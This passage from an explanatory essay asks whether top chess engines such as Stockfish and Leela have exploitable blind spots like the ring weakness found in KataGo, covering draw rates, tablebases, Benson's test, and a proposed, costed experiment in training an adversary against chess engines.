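| Stockfish 17.1 against a newer version, two minutes a side | Engines' choice | 100 | 100% |
| The same, one minute a side | Engines' choice | 100 | 98% |
| Stockfish 16.1 against itself, 30 seconds a side | Prepared set | 500 | 94% |
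| Stockfish 17.1 with and without tablebases, ten seconds a side | One side about a pawn ahead | 50,000 | 45% |
| Engine championship final, 2026 | Strongly unbalanced | 100 | 36% |

Stockfish often holds a draw against itself even with a pawn's disadvantage and ten seconds for the game. Stronger engines also stay within the drawing margin more often. From the same openings, Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of its games and Stockfish 11 drew 71%.

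Draws can hide a large difference in strength between chess engines. In one-minute games, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17 to match it. With equal time, according to *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 outscored it by 164 Elo points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from a more balanced set. Stockfish 14 presumably made as many inferior moves in both tests, but more of them left the result unchanged in the balanced openings.

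All these rates come from strong opponents playing ordinary chess. They show that Stockfish rarely makes a losing mistake in the positions such games produce. KataGo also made few losing mistakes in ordinary games.

### Whether a large blunder would fit inside the margin

KataGo's mistakes against the ring attack were far too large for a drawing margin to have saved it. If any result within 40 points counted as a draw in Go, the adversary would still have won all eight games it won in FAR AI's sample. A chess engine with an equally serious blind spot would lose its queen or get checkmated, so draws alone can't explain why nobody has found such a blind spot in chess.

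Draws make it harder for a weak player to win by exploiting a mistake. An adversary that plays badly soon has a lost position, as the Go adversary did by move 9 in the game that Pelrine analysed. Suppose it is behind by an amount *d* when the victim makes a mistake worth *b*. In Go, the adversary is now winning if *b* > *d*, but in chess, where a lead of up to *m* is still a draw, it needs *b* > *d* + *m*.

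In Go, exploiting one mistake can gain an enormous amount, because a single ring of stones may decide a third of the board. In chess, the largest loss short of the king is a queen, and a weak player may be further behind than that after 30 moves. Only checkmate outweighs any deficit. An exploit that won games would therefore probably have to end in an attack on the king, or work before the adversary had spoiled its own position. Many attacks on the king consist of checks and captures, the moves that engines search best.

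The margin also helps the adversary, because a mistake worth between *d* − *m* and *d* + *m* gives it a draw. An adversary rated 800 points below Stockfish that drew half its games would score about 25 times as much as expected. The weaker side in chess can draw in several ways, including stalemates and fortresses. Tomašev and colleagues describe stalemate as an important one, and when they changed the rules to make it a win for the stronger side, a larger share of AlphaZero's games had a winner. According to Stockfish's notes on version 18, changes to the search let the engine detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses significantly better than before, so earlier versions had room to improve in the positions an adversary playing for a draw would want.

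The drawing margin thus makes winning exploits harder to find and drawing exploits easier to find. An attacker who counted only wins could miss the drawing exploits.

### Learning from games without a win

Draws can also stop an attacker from learning at all. An AlphaZero-type attacker adjusts its value output *v* to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the result of the game. If it loses every game, *z* is always −1, and the network minimizes the error by predicting −1 for every position. These values don't distinguish one move from another, so the search's visits mostly follow the existing policy output. Training the policy output on those visits changes it little.

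Timbers and colleagues blame this problem for the failure of their 2020 chess attacker against all but an early version of the victim engine. The attacker found no exploit at the start, so it never won and had no signal to learn from. Repeated runs gave similar results.

A draw scores better than a loss, so an attacker that sometimes draws can learn to draw more often. But once it draws every game, *z* is constant again and training can settle on drawing. Scoring draws as losses could prevent this, but the attacker would then have no reward to learn from at the start. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where not losing means winning.

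A chess attacker can draw games even against an easy opponent. The 2020 attacker drew roughly 10% of its games against a player that moved at random, which would account for the 90% score that Timbers and colleagues reported in 2022.

The missing signal could plausibly explain the failure against the stronger engines, but so could the way the attacker predicted its victim's replies. Its search used only the victim's policy output, which in chess could not beat Stockfish at its lowest strength setting, while the full engine with search could beat Stockfish at level 5. The attacker's search therefore modeled a much weaker opponent than the one it faced. This shortcut was probably less of a problem in Go, where the victim's policy output alone won every game against two older programs. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to separate the two explanations, such as giving the chess attacker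 an exact model of the victim's search.

Timbers and colleagues suggest a remedy for the missing signal. They would first train the attacker's network on the victim's self-play games to predict moves and results, then start the attack from that network instead of a randomly initialized one. This would give the attacker some competence, but also the victim's habits and perhaps its misjudgements.

Wang and colleagues' adversary could learn even from lost games, because KataGo's training method also makes the network predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end of the game. Neither prediction helps to choose a move during play, but learning to make them shapes the layers that the policy and value outputs also use. A lost game still shows which player owned each of the 361 points. If the adversary captures a group in one corner but loses by 100 points, the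 final ownership of that corner reflects the capture, although the result of the game does not.

A chess attacker could train on similar targets, such as which pieces will survive or how much material each side will have ten moves later. It could also start, as tournament organisers do, from unbalanced openings, with the victim on the worse side. Even when Stockfish played an almost identical copy of itself, 55% of games from such openings had a winner. An attacker that learned to win from a large advantage could move on to smaller ones, and finally to the normal starting position. No published attack on a chess engine seems to have used either idea.

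### How programmers build a tablebase

A tablebase starts from finished games and works backwards. For one combination of pieces, such as king and rook against king, the program does the following:

1. It lists every arrangement of those pieces, with White to move and with Black to move.
2. It marks every position in which the side to move is checkmated as lost.
3. It marks a position as won if the side to move has at least one move to a lost position.
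4. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a won position for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

The number of rounds before the program marks a position gives the distance to checkmate. A tablebase doesn't use an evaluation, so it can't have a blind spot unless the program has errors.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, and a pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, so the program needs the finished tables for every combination that can arise in these ways. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess website Lichess, gives an example with eight pieces. Solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly requires the tables for 175 other eight-piece endings. Assuming that pawns always become queens would reduce that to eight, but some results would be wrong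 because a player occasionally has to promote to a lesser piece.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tablebases for seven pieces, counting both kings, as Lichess announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions, leaving out only the few in which a player may still castle. Older seven-piece tables took up about 140 terabytes in 2012, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, while this set takes up a little over 18.

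For each position, the tablebase set stores the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move that preserves that result. The distance matters because a player who followed the shortest path to checkmate might reach the fifty-move limit first.

### Eight pieces in 2026

There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, about 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess has published results for only 1.3% of them, which take up about 69 terabytes. But this set includes about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practical games.

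Marc Bourzutschky, who generated these tables, chose positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture occurs. Any move without a capture therefore leads to another position in the set, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, so a programmer can solve the set without the other eight-piece tables. Two opposed pawns have only 120 possible placements, compared with 2,256 for two unrestricted pawns. Such a pair often survives to the endgame because every game starts with eight.

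Lichess does not expect a full set of eight-piece tables soon. In May 2026 Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that could in principle make them on ordinary hardware. By then it had finished two of the 2,520 tables needed, one for a king and six knights against a bare king and one for four knights against two rooks. Neither is of much practical use. The second took under six hours, but de Man expects the largest tables without pawns to take about 12 days each and the largest with one pawn about a month.

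The whole set would take up 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes, and de Man doesn't expect anyone to complete it before the end of 2030. Another programmer in the discussion hoped to compute it in about three years, using 150 large hard disks and taking five hours per table, but de Man considers that far too optimistic.

### What the tables add to an engine

Stockfish uses tablebases in two ways, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, another page of its documentation. If the position on the board has too many pieces for the tables, Stockfish looks up positions that its search reaches after captures and uses the exact results instead of its own evaluation. If the position is in the tables, Stockfish first discards every move that would give up a win or a draw, then searches the rest. Users have to download the tables separately, so many copies of Stockfish run without them.

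Tablebases once made Stockfish noticeably stronger. The developers played versions of the engine with six-piece tables against the same versions without them. *Useful data* gives a gain of 14 to 17 Elo points for versions 6 to 11, 7 points for version 12 (the first with a neural network), and 2.7 for version 15. In the match that Uski quotes, Stockfish 17.1 gained 1.26 points over 50,000 games, with an error margin of 1.46, so the true gain may be zero.

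Seven-piece tables seem to add no more. Uski (2025), in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, reports a gain of 1.77 Elo, with an error margin of 1.53, over about 38,000 games, or roughly one extra game point every 400 games. Another forum member objected that the test had used six-piece tables, but the files took up 8.5 terabytes, far more than a six-piece set needs.

These figures measure average strength against a nearly identical opponent that is not trying to reach any particular ending, so they are weak evidence about an opponent that is. Wang and colleagues' patch against the pass attack reduced that attack's win rate to zero but left KataGo about as strong as before in ordinary games. Tablebases could likewise help Stockfish resist a particular exploit while adding almost nothing to its rating.

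Endgame tablebases protect Stockfish against some drawing exploits, but only those that involve few pieces. An adversary might, for example, try to lure Stockfish into exchanging pieces to reach an ending that its evaluation rates as won but is really a draw. If seven pieces or fewer would remain, the search finds the correct result in the tables before Stockfish commits to the exchange. Tablebases also help Stockfish win the endings it reaches with an advantage.

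Endgame tablebases would hardly affect an attack that wins in the middlegame. A search from a position with 20 pieces reaches the seven-piece tables only along lines with at least 13 captures. In a locked position, where captures are rare, it doesn't reach them at all. The fortress publicised by the Penrose Institute has more than twice as many pieces as the tables cover. After a middlegame blunder, the tables would only show that the engine was losing.

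Tablebases settle many games between equally strong engines. In the 2024–25 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, 34% of games ended when the tablebases gave the result and 19% ended in checkmate, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Most of the rest ended under the tournament's rule for declaring draws. But the tablebases could decide a game only if it stayed close until few pieces were left, and an adversary with a middlegame exploit would avoid that.

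### Benson's test in Go

Go has nothing like a seven-piece tablebase. Captures in chess reduce the number of pieces until the tables cover the position, while a Go board fills up, and researchers have solved only very small boards exactly. The nearest equivalent is a test that the computer scientist David Benson published in 1976. It identifies unconditionally alive groups, meaning the opponent could not capture them even if their owner passed on every turn.

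To test Black's groups, a program finds every area of the board that Black's stones enclose, including any white stones inside. An area is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The program then repeatedly discards every group with fewer than two vital areas and every area that borders a discarded group. When there is nothing left to discard, the remaining groups are unconditionally alive. Two vital areas protect a group for the same reason that two eyes do.

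Benson's test for unconditionally alive groups in Go needs no search, and like a tablebase it is never wrong. KataGo's rules build on the same idea to define secure territory, and Wang and colleagues' patch against the pass attack relies on that definition.

A tablebase gives the correct result for every position it covers, while Benson's test either proves that a group is alive or gives no answer. The test gives no answer for most groups in the middle of a game, including many that a beginner could see are safe.

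The sixteen-stone ring in the earlier diagram is an example. The only empty point inside it, D4, has white stones on all four sides, so it is not a liberty of the ring and the inside is not a vital area. The ring has no other vital area, so Benson's test does not prove it alive. If Black plays D4 and captures the eight white stones, the ring is safe in practice. Every empty point inside is then a liberty of the ring, but these points form only one connected area, and the test requires two. The test therefore gives no answer either when White can still capture the ring or after Black has saved it.

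## Are chess engines robust or less thoroughly attacked

None of the differences between Go and chess rules out a blind spot in a chess engine. Any estimate of how likely one is therefore depends largely on how strongly the fact that nobody has found one counts as evidence against it.

### The case for robustness

People who consider chess engines robust mostly say so in passing. Jouni Uski, for example, called Stockfish's chess "practically perfect" in the title of a report on its drawn matches against itself. The best argument for this view is that chess engines have faced strong opponents for decades, and the weaknesses those opponents exposed have not lasted.

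Competition has made chess engines far stronger. *PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3,692 for Stockfish 18 and an estimated 2,747 for the first version, which should score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. New kinds of opponent have also exposed particular errors. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, the chess commentator Daniel King picked out two positions that Stockfish had misjudged and that were essential to the outcome. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares later versions of Stockfish on such positions and finds that the switch to a neural network in Stockfish 12 greatly improved the evaluations.

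People have looked for weaknesses too. Without a trained adversary, grandmasters discovered that engines handled locked positions badly. Anyone can play a frozen copy of Stockfish as often as they like and change their approach after each loss. Wang and colleagues remark that people who do this with Go bots are in a sense running adversarial attacks on them. If a club player had a trick that reliably beat Stockfish, other players would probably soon hear of it.

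### The case against

KataGo had withstood similar scrutiny. Enthusiasts and professionals studied with it for three years, and its developer knew that engines misjudged rings, yet nobody used this weakness to win regularly until researchers trained an adversary. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks by learning programs may be an important way to uncover weaknesses that are otherwise hard to find. Fluri and colleagues, whose consistency checks found errors in both Leela and Stockfish, warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". They think stronger systems may err so rarely that only a guided search can find the errors.

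Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding blind spots because it measures average results. If a blind spot made Stockfish lose one full point in every 10,000 ordinary games, its rating would fall by about 0.07 Elo. The 50,000-game match that measured the value of tablebases had an error margin of 1.46 Elo, about 20 times as large, so a test of that size could not detect the weakness. An adversary that could steer games towards the same blind spot might exploit it in most of them.

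Matches between engines are unlikely to reveal a blind spot that both engines share. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all rated endangered rings as safe, so none of them would have tried to capture one. The two leading chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, use different search methods, which makes a shared blind spot less likely, but Stockfish's network learned from positions that a Leela Chess Zero network had scored. Stockfish's developers improved its judgement after its match against AlphaZero, but years of games against similar engines had not led them to do so.

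There is also little incentive to look for weaknesses. In the 2023 online discussion of the Go attack, one commenter argued that people might never find another weakness in Go engines because few would search for one. Another thought that such weaknesses obviously exist, and speculated that Go and chess networks, with about 100 million parameters, might be a thousand times too small to be free of them. The Leela network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) does have about 109 million parameters, but the factor of a thousand comes from a rough analogy with image recognition, so it is weak evidence about chess.

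These arguments explain how a chess exploit could have escaped notice. They give much less reason to think that one exists.

### The effort so far

The table lists the trained attacks on Go and chess engines. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks, and "network outputs" means the attacker had gray-box access to the victim.

| Victim | Victim's strength | Attacker's training | Access | Result |
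|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaZero-type engine, 2020 | Beat two older programs in every game, even without search | 68 TPUs for a day | Policy output | Won at every search setting |
| Go: AlphaZero-type engine, 2022, 800 visits | Between the human top 300 and slightly above the best | – | Policy output | Won 65%, according to Wang and colleagues |
| Go: KataGo, 2022, no search | Weak professional | 20 GPU-days | Network outputs | Won 99.9% |
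| Go: KataGo, 2022, 4,096 visits | Far above any human | 2,223 GPU-days | Network outputs | Won 95.7% |
| Go: KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024 | Far above any human | 6% to 13% of the victim's | Network outputs | Won 47% to 91% at 512 or 4,096 visits |
| Go: KataGo after nine rounds of hardening | Far above any human | 5% to 26% of the victim's | Network outputs | Won 4% to 59% at 4,096 visits |
| Go: vision transformer, 65,536 visits | Above the best humans | About 2,630 GPU-days | Network outputs | Won 78% |
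| Chess: AlphaZero-type engine, early version | Weak | 68 TPUs for a day | Policy output | Won |
| Chess: AlphaZero-type engine, later versions | The strongest beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher | 68 TPUs for a day | Policy output | Failed |
| Chess: Leela Chess Zero | Far above any human | No known attempt | – | – |
| Chess: Stockfish | Far above any human | No known attempt | – | – |

The strength of the 2022 AlphaZero-type Go engine is uncertain because DeepMind never released it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three other programs. The comparison with GNU Go placed it among the top 300 human players, the one with Pachi placed it between the top 100 and just below the best, and the one with AlphaGo placed it slightly above the former champion Lee Sedol.

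The chess attack used much less computation than the attack that beat KataGo at superhuman settings. The chips can't be compared exactly, but even if one TPU did the work of four V100s, 68 TPUs would do only 272 GPU-days of work in a day. According to Tseng and colleagues, the Go adversary took 164 GPU-days to first beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search, and it was not yet attacking rings. It needed about 750 GPU-days to win 65% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. With only as much computation as the chess attack, the Go attack would almost certainly have found nothing that worked against a superhuman KataGo.

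Timbers and colleagues also took their training settings from the AlphaZero paper and did not tune them, because the experiments were too expensive. Better settings might have helped, especially in chess, where their attacker could not win often enough to learn.

### What silence proves

Suppose that half of 200 chess engines have an exploit. If an attack finds an existing exploit 10% of the time, it succeeds against 10 engines and fails against 190. Of those 190, 90 have an exploit, so a failed attack lowers the chance that an engine has one only from 50% to 47%. If the attack finds an existing exploit 90% of the time, it fails against 110 engines, of which 10 have one, so a failed attack lowers the chance to 9%.

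In general, let *p* be the probability of an exploit before the attack and *d* the probability that the attack would find it if it existed. After a failure, the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Probability before the attack | After a failure, *d* = 10% | After a failure, *d* = 50% | After a failure, *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

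The 2020 chess attack had a low *d*, since it missed wins that Stockfish would have found easily. Its failure is even less informative about Leela because the attack targeted different and much weaker engines.

Repeating a weak attack adds much evidence only if the attempts could fail for different reasons. If ten independent attacks failed, each with a 10% chance (*d*) of finding an exploit if one existed, the probability that an exploit exists would fall from 50% to 26%. Ten failed runs of the same program with the same settings would lower it much less.

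It is harder to assess how well public play finds weaknesses. Players found that chess engines have trouble with locked positions. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers mentions two weaknesses of Go engines that people already knew about, ladders and the Flying Dagger opening, which developers have since countered. But players failed to exploit rings, and they missed the trick that makes KataGo give away two stones. Players therefore found three of these five weaknesses, but the count leaves out any that nobody has found, so it probably overstates how well public play works.

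Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that chess engines have a comparable exploit. If public play would have found such an exploit half the time, the lack of a known one lowers that estimate to 33%. The starting estimate is itself a choice. Trained adversaries have beaten every strong Go engine that Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues attacked, at least at some level of search, which is a reason to start higher. The short, forcing refutations in chess are a reason to start lower. Someone who started at 80% would still be at 67%, so the lack of a known exploit leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

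### An experiment that would settle most of it

A trained attack on a top chess engine, with enough computation for a high *d*, would be much more informative than more years of public play. Wang and colleagues proposed trying their method on strong systems in other games, and Tseng and colleagues recommended testing robustness in other domains. Nobody seems to have announced such an attack on Leela or Stockfish.

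Leela's own community has adapted the engine for odds chess, in which one side starts without some of its pieces and so has to rely on the opponent's mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) proposes a modified tree search inspired by this work. It cites the Go attack, but it aims to reduce the compute needed for training. This kind of search could be a good starting point for an attack on chess engines, because an adversary that plays badly also has to win from lost positions.

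The experiment would begin with victim-play against a frozen Leela network that plays directly from its policy output. The adversary's network should be much smaller than Leela's, so that it cannot win by playing better chess. The attackers would first train the smaller network to predict the moves and results of Leela's self-play games, as Timbers and colleagues suggested.

Some training games could start from positions that Leela is likely to misplay, such as the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes positions, most of them crowded with pieces, that Stockfish often needs a long search to solve. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move to help decide whether a position is counter-intuitive. An attacker could reward an adversary for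 reaching positions where that depth is large. Neither paper tested whether a player could force an engine into such positions.

Once the adversary scored well against Leela without search, the attackers would give Leela two visits, then four, and so on up to several thousand. Leela is already superhuman at 400. They would count draws as well as wins. They would also fix the training budget in advance, since the Go team nearly cancelled its run a few days before the adversary started to win.

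The same program would then need to attack a Go engine with the same budget. The obvious choice is the 2022 KataGo network, which has a known weakness. If the attack didn't find that weakness, its failure in chess would be only weak evidence that chess engines are robust.

A Go control cannot show how well the method works in chess, where draws make learning harder. Researchers could test this by retraining a copy of Leela to misjudge one uncommon kind of position, such as a particular locked pawn structure, and checking that it still played ordinary chess about as well as before. A separate team, unaware of the weakness, would then attack the copy. Repeating this with several planted weaknesses would give a direct estimate of *d*, though real weaknesses could be harder to find than planted ones.

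Stockfish would be the last target, and it would search a fixed number of positions per move so that the result did not depend on the hardware. A sensible starting point is 81,000 positions, at which Fluri and colleagues found it level with Leela at 400 visits. Stockfish has no policy output, so the adversary would have to predict its replies by running short Stockfish searches. The games should start from many different openings so that the adversary cannot memorise a win.

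### What it would cost

A rough estimate from published figures is that a chess attack would take about 17% as much computation as the Go attack, or 370 GPU-days, if it needed as many games and increased the victim's search in the same way. The Leela network with 109 million parameters applies each parameter to all 64 squares, with one multiplication and one addition per square, so one evaluation takes about 14 billion operations. Wang and colleagues measured about 33 billion for the KataGo network they attacked. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, while games against the ring adversary often run past 200.

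Draws could greatly increase the compute needed, because an adversary that cannot force checkmate may play on for a long time. If games averaged 400 moves, five times the usual length, the total would rise to about 1,850 GPU-days. The 2,223 GPU-days used for the Go adversary would be enough for games of either length, unless chess needed many more games.

Three runs with that budget, against Leela, KataGo and a copy of Leela with a planted weakness, would take about 6,670 V100 GPU-days. By Wang and colleagues' conversion, an 80 GB A100 GPU does the work of about 3.2 V100s, so 64 A100s would finish the three runs in about a month.

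Running Stockfish would add little to the computation needed for an attack. *Neural Networks for Chess* reports that Stockfish 14 searches about 5 million positions a second, so a search of 81,000 positions takes about 16 milliseconds. At that rate, one computer could play Stockfish's side of a million games in about a week. Predicting Stockfish's replies in those games would take the same computer another four weeks if the adversary made 300 predictions a move, with a search of 1,000 positions for each.

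Comparing the adversary's computation with its victim's would be harder, because the amount used to train Leela appears to be unpublished.

### How to read the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The attack on KataGo fails | The program or the budget is inadequate, and the chess results mean little |
| The attack on KataGo succeeds, but the adversary misses the planted weaknesses | The method works poorly in chess, so its failure against the real Leela is weak evidence |
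| Both controls succeed, but the adversary never beats Leela, even without search | Leela probably has no weakness that this much computation can find |
| The adversary beats Leela only when Leela searches little | Chess networks have blind spots, but search corrects them quickly |
| The adversary often draws with a superhuman Leela but rarely wins | Leela has a blind spot, and the drawing margin limits the damage |
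| The adversary beats a superhuman Leela but not Stockfish | Stockfish's search or fast evaluation protects it, or the adversary predicts its replies too poorly |
| The adversary beats both at superhuman settings | Chess engines seemed safe mainly because nobody had attacked them this way |

If both controls succeeded and the planted weaknesses put *d* near 90%, a complete failure against Leela would lower a 50% estimate that it has a comparable weakness to about 9%. The lower estimate would apply mainly to the network attacked. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that the adversary that tricked the strongest KataGo network into passing won almost every game against it, but only about 22% against an earlier KataGo network. Several Leela networks would therefore need testing, and each test after the first could start from an adversary that could already play chess.
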